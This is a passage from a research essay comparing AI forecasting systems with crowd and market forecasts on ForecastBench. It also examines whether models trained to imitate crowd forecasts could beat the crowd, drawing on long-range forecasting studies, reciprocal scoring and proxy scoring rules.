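Even this lead may come from newer information. The comparison used the crowd forecast in the prompt, which was about ten days old, while BLF could search for news up to the due date and look up recent prices on Polymarket and Manifold. In Dominus's larger set of questions, the ten-day delay accounted for 0.0076, nearly equal to BLF's lead of 0.008. The delay may have mattered less on Murphy's questions, which were easier. A fair test would compare BLF with the price on the due date.

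BLF significantly beat a simple baseline on market and dataset questions combined. None of the three leading systems from April 2026 did so in the same test. But BLF's clear advantage was on dataset questions, where the baseline used historical frequencies because there was no crowd forecast.

### How the leading systems work

*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, includes Cassi's and xAI's own descriptions of their methods. The institute says Cassi's later entry has a similar design with incremental improvements.

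| System | How it makes a forecast | Does it see the crowd's forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi | Breaks the question into smaller ones, searches for news, gets forecasts from several LLMs and has another LLM combine them | Yes, and an LLM reconsiders if the forecast is far from the price |
| xAI's Grok 4.20 | One LLM searches the web and X and runs code; the system averages eight forecasts | Yes |
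| BLF | One LLM searches and updates a summary; the system combines five runs and recalibrates | Yes |
| GreeneiBot2, the top bot in Metaculus's spring tournament | Several AI research tools gather evidence, and the system combines repeated LLM forecasts | Not the professionals' forecasts |

Reviewing its disagreements with the price improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01, so the crowd's forecast accounts for a good part of its accuracy. Less is public about some of the other leaders. Torchcast, whose entries were ahead on dataset questions in July, uses both commercial LLMs and models it trained itself. Jeffrey Liang built the bot that won the Metaculus Cup by himself, and estimates that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* concludes that when everyone uses leading LLMs, the software around them makes a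 much larger difference.

None of these systems is known to have been trained to match crowd forecasts, so even a clear win over the market wouldn't disprove the ceiling on models that were. The 442 entries that lost to the market don't support the ceiling either, since most of their developers weren't training models to match the crowd.

A developer could use ForecastBench to test whether a model trained to imitate the crowd can beat it. The model would forecast without seeing the market price, and its accuracy would be compared with that of the price on the due date. In its first two years, the benchmark accumulated 3,175 resolved market questions with the necessary prices on record, about enough to detect a gain of 0.005. But on about half of the market questions, the price is within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room for improvement. To gain 0.005 overall, the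 model would have to beat the crowd by nearly 0.01 on the rest.

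## Does the answer change for questions that resolve late or never?

A developer can test an imitation-trained model against the crowd when enough questions resolve within months. This test isn't possible for questions about the year 2100, yet crowd labels are most attractive for such questions. The developer can only measure the model's gain over the crowd on questions that resolve soon and assume a similar gain on long-range ones.

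What has to stay the same is fairly specific. Let v be the variance of the crowd's forecasts among questions that look identical to the model. Let s be the number of points by which the chance of the event rises, on average, for each point that the crowd is above its usual forecast for such questions. For a perfectly trained imitator, the general formula becomes

Brier(crowd) − Brier(model) = v(1 − 2s).

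Pure noise means an s of 0, and private information that the crowd weighs correctly means an s of 1.

A developer can estimate v from the crowd's forecasts alone, but needs outcomes to estimate s. A developer who expects a gain on short-term questions to carry over to long-term ones must therefore assume that s stays below one half. A change in v can change the size of the gain but can't turn it into a loss.

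### How accurate are people 25 years ahead?

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored some unusually old forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, 13 and 34 forecasters estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions. These are the average Brier scores:

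| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The base-rate columns are for a forecaster who always predicts the share of events that happened, a share nobody could have known in advance. The human forecasters beat that forecaster even at 25 years, so their long-range forecasts had some value as labels. But Tetlock and colleagues had picked slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a chance. The forecasters also worked quickly, spending about a minute on each country, and only three countries changed their nuclear status.

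The same data provide a small test of whether results from one time horizon or subject carry over to another. On average, the nuclear forecasts were 2 percentage points too high at five years, about right at ten and 6 points too high at 25. A developer who had checked only the ten-year forecasts would have missed the 25-year error, which adds at least 0.0036 to the Brier score. The border forecasts were about 3 points too low at 25 years, so a correction fitted to one subject would have made forecasts on the other worse.

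These errors are shared, so they cancel when we compare an imitator with its crowd. The evidence on s is more encouraging for the imitator. Averaging people's forecasts helped most at 25 years. At that range, a simple average also slightly beat a more complex method for combining different pieces of information, though the complex method did better at 5 and 10 years. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people's 25-year forecasts may differ largely because of noise. If so, s probably falls as questions take longer to resolve. But the difference between the two methods was slight, and s depends on the variation left after averaging.

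### What changes about the crowd

Long questions usually attract fewer forecasters, who get less feedback and may rely more on common beliefs. The likely effects are:

| Change | Noise | Private information | Shared error | Model compared with the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer forecasters | More | Less | About the same | Better |
| Weaker feedback | More | Weighed less reliably | More | Probably better |
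| Common beliefs | Less | Less | More | Could go either way |

With fewer forecasters, averaging cancels less of their individual noise. In the earlier example with independent errors, averaging 12 people instead of 100 would raise the noise variance from 0.0004 to 0.0033. Without feedback, people don't learn how much weight to give their evidence, and a model gains by ignoring private information that the crowd overreacts to. Feedback would also have corrected shared errors, so without it the model may beat its crowd more easily even though both are further from the truth.

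The effect of shared beliefs is harder to predict. For example, in 1997, 11 specialists on nuclear proliferation gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and 40% within a hundred. The standard deviation of their answers rose from 5 percentage points to 32. If their answers differed only because of independent noise, the noise variance of the average would be 0.0002 at ten years and 0.0093 at a hundred, and an imitator could gain about forty times as much on the longer question.

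But much of the disagreement followed from people's general views. Across all 34 forecasters, those who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile expected more nuclear war, and the correlation rose from 0.55 at ten years to 0.77 at a hundred. A model trained on crowd forecasts averages out such beliefs if each question has a different panel, because the mix of beliefs then varies unpredictably. But if one panel answers every question, its beliefs affect all the labels in the same way, and the model learns them as shared error.

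When a question resolves late or never, the choice of panel can matter more than the noise in that panel's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* looks back at a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast long-term risks to humanity. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. A model trained to match the expert median would learn a risk six times as high as one trained to match the superforecaster median.

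Short-term accuracy doesn't settle which labels to use, because the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the institute found that superforecasters underestimated it more. This is some reason to doubt their lower estimates of risks from AI, but a forecaster who misjudged test scores could still be right about extinction. The misses on AI may also be highly correlated, as Astral Codex Ten points out, which would make them weaker evidence about skill than the same number of independent misses.

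The Brier score barely separates the two groups in this dispute. If one group is exactly right, the other's error adds only 0.0025 to its score. For catastrophes, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes forecasters for giving a tiny probability to something that then happens.

### People rewarded for matching a panel

*Reciprocal scoring* rewards people for predicting another panel's forecasts, so it can be used on questions that will never resolve. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested it in *Reciprocal Scoring* on questions that did resolve. In early June 2021, they asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices.

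The researchers assigned them at random to three groups. In the first, the five people closest to the actual outcomes would each win $100. In the second, the prizes would go to the five closest to a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, the winners would be drawn by lot. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions. The table gives the median person's error relative to the control group's average, in standard deviations, so more negative numbers are better:

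| Group | Error of the central forecast | Error over the whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Rewarded for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the central forecast, the main measure, people rewarded for matching a panel of superforecasters were statistically tied with people rewarded for accuracy. On the second measure, they did slightly worse (p = 0.03). Rewarding people for matching the panel therefore worked almost as well as rewarding them for accuracy. But they did not overtake the superforecasters, who were also more skilled and spent about three times as long on the survey.

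Unlike an imitation-trained model, these people never saw the panel's forecasts, so the obvious way to guess what careful forecasters would say was to think carefully about the question. The model is trained on thousands of the crowd's forecasts and can learn the crowd's habits directly.

Even for people, the method draws out honest beliefs only under certain conditions. The best answer is whatever you expect the other panel to say, which matches your own belief only if you expect that panel to be unbiased and to know what you know. Karger and colleagues discuss both problems. A forecaster who thinks the others are too optimistic about pandemics should report a number they consider too optimistic. One who has read a relevant article in a little-known language should ignore it unless the others have probably found it too. Everyone might also settle on a lazy answer such as zero. In Karger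 and colleagues' simplest model, this can't happen if everyone knows that at least one forecaster will do the work and expects that others who do the work will reach the same answer.

The proposed remedies are panels with strong track records and large teams that share information. If each member has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, a team of 50 would miss it 0.5% of the time. But Karger and colleagues used teams of a dozen when they applied the method to rank pandemic policies, and a team that size would miss the article 28% of the time.

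These remedies work by making forecasters trust the other panel, so they wouldn't stop a model from learning the panel's predictable biases.

### Scoring forecasts without outcomes

A *proxy scoring rule* replaces the outcome with an estimate of the event's true chance. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, give a forecast y the score 1 − (y − r)², where r is the proxy. They prove that this score rewards honest forecasts if and only if the proxy is right on average, whatever the event's true chance.

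They tested the rule on 98 questions from the intelligence tournament, using the forecasters' own extremized average as the proxy. After 30 questions, scoring against the proxy identified the better of two forecasters an estimated 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scoring against actual outcomes. With four questions or fewer, the proxy worked slightly better than outcomes because it is less noisy.

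To compare a model's forecast f with a crowd forecast q, we need to know how the proxy's errors affect the result. If the proxy is too high by e, the measured gain is

true gain + 2e(f − q).

The proxy's error does no harm on average if it is unrelated to the difference between the model's and the crowd's forecasts. The crowd's forecast can't serve as the proxy because it would always favour the crowd.

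*Peer prediction* methods instead score forecasters by how their answers relate to other people's across many questions. Wang, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, use these scores to average only the forecasts of roughly the top-scoring tenth of a crowd. They report consistent improvements over four standard ways of combining forecasts on 14 datasets. A developer could use the method to get better training labels.

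One of the five scoring methods they tried treats another forecaster's yes-or-no vote as an unreliable outcome. Suppose such votes are wrong 20% of the time, whichever way the event turns out. A forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09 if the event happens. The method gives it a score of −0.043 when the vote is yes and 0.623 when the vote is no. If the event happens, the vote is yes 80% of the time, so the scores average to 0.09.

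The method has to estimate the 20% from patterns in the forecasts. To do so, Wang and colleagues assume that the questions are independent and similar in kind, and that people's evidence is independent given the outcome. Shared beliefs about the far future break the second assumption. If most forecasters make the same mistake, their agreement looks like accuracy, and the method may favour the people who share it most fully.

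### Partial checks

Some long questions have already resolved, including 82 with a 25-year horizon in Tetlock and colleagues' data. If a crowd typically differed from its usual forecast by 10 points, an estimate of s from these 82 questions would have a standard error of about 0.36. An estimate of 0.3 would then be compatible with anything from −0.4 to 1.0, a range that includes both pure noise and perfect private information. The true uncertainty would be larger, because some of the same countries appear in both years. Adding other old forecasts is difficult. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that many are too vague to score or concern quantities for which reliable data no longer exist.

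Today's LLMs were also trained on text about what happened after 1997. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the ideal test would use an AI with no knowledge of modern events. Another option is to use a simulated world. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about the growth of civilizations, to study how well AIs forecast the effects of a change. Researchers can replay a game from the same point many times and observe the range of outcomes. They could measure s the same way for events centuries ahead in the game, but they would again have to assume that the answer applies to the real world.

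A second check is whether related forecasts are consistent. If an event has the same independent chance f in each of T periods, its chance of happening at least once is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ, so a 10% chance every five years becomes 41% over 25 years. In Tetlock and colleagues' data, most people whose shortest-range forecast was 10% or more raised their longer-range forecasts by less than this formula implies, and a model trained on such forecasts would learn to do the same. Smaller increases can be correct if the risk falls over time, but it is always a mistake to give an event a lower chance of happening within ten years than within five.

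Correcting inconsistent forecasts can sometimes be shown to improve them before the outcome is known. Suppose a crowd gives a 30% chance that an event will happen and, on a separate question, a 60% chance that it won't. Changing these to 35% and 65% improves the average Brier score by 0.0025 whether or not the event happens. But consistent forecasts can still be badly wrong, as when a model answers 50% to every yes/no question and its opposite.

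The third check is whether the model predicts where the crowd will move. It uses later crowd forecasts as the proxy r rather than as training labels. Suppose the crowd says 60%, the model says 50% and the true chance is 50%. If the same people return a year later and say 58%, the model looks worse by 0.006 in squared error, although it is actually better by 0.01. The forecasters kept most of their original error, so the proxy's error is related to the difference between the crowd and the model.

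A new panel avoids this problem if its random errors are unrelated to the first panel's, even if both panels have the same shared error. For each x, a perfectly trained imitator doesn't differ from the crowd on average, so an error that depends only on x cancels out of the comparison. The check could therefore show that a model is more accurate than the first panel on questions about 2100, even if both are far from the truth.

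The new panel must also know everything relevant that the first panel knew. Otherwise, the first panel's private information will look like noise, and the model will appear better than it is. The new panel's members shouldn't see the model's forecasts, because that alone might move their own forecasts towards the model's.
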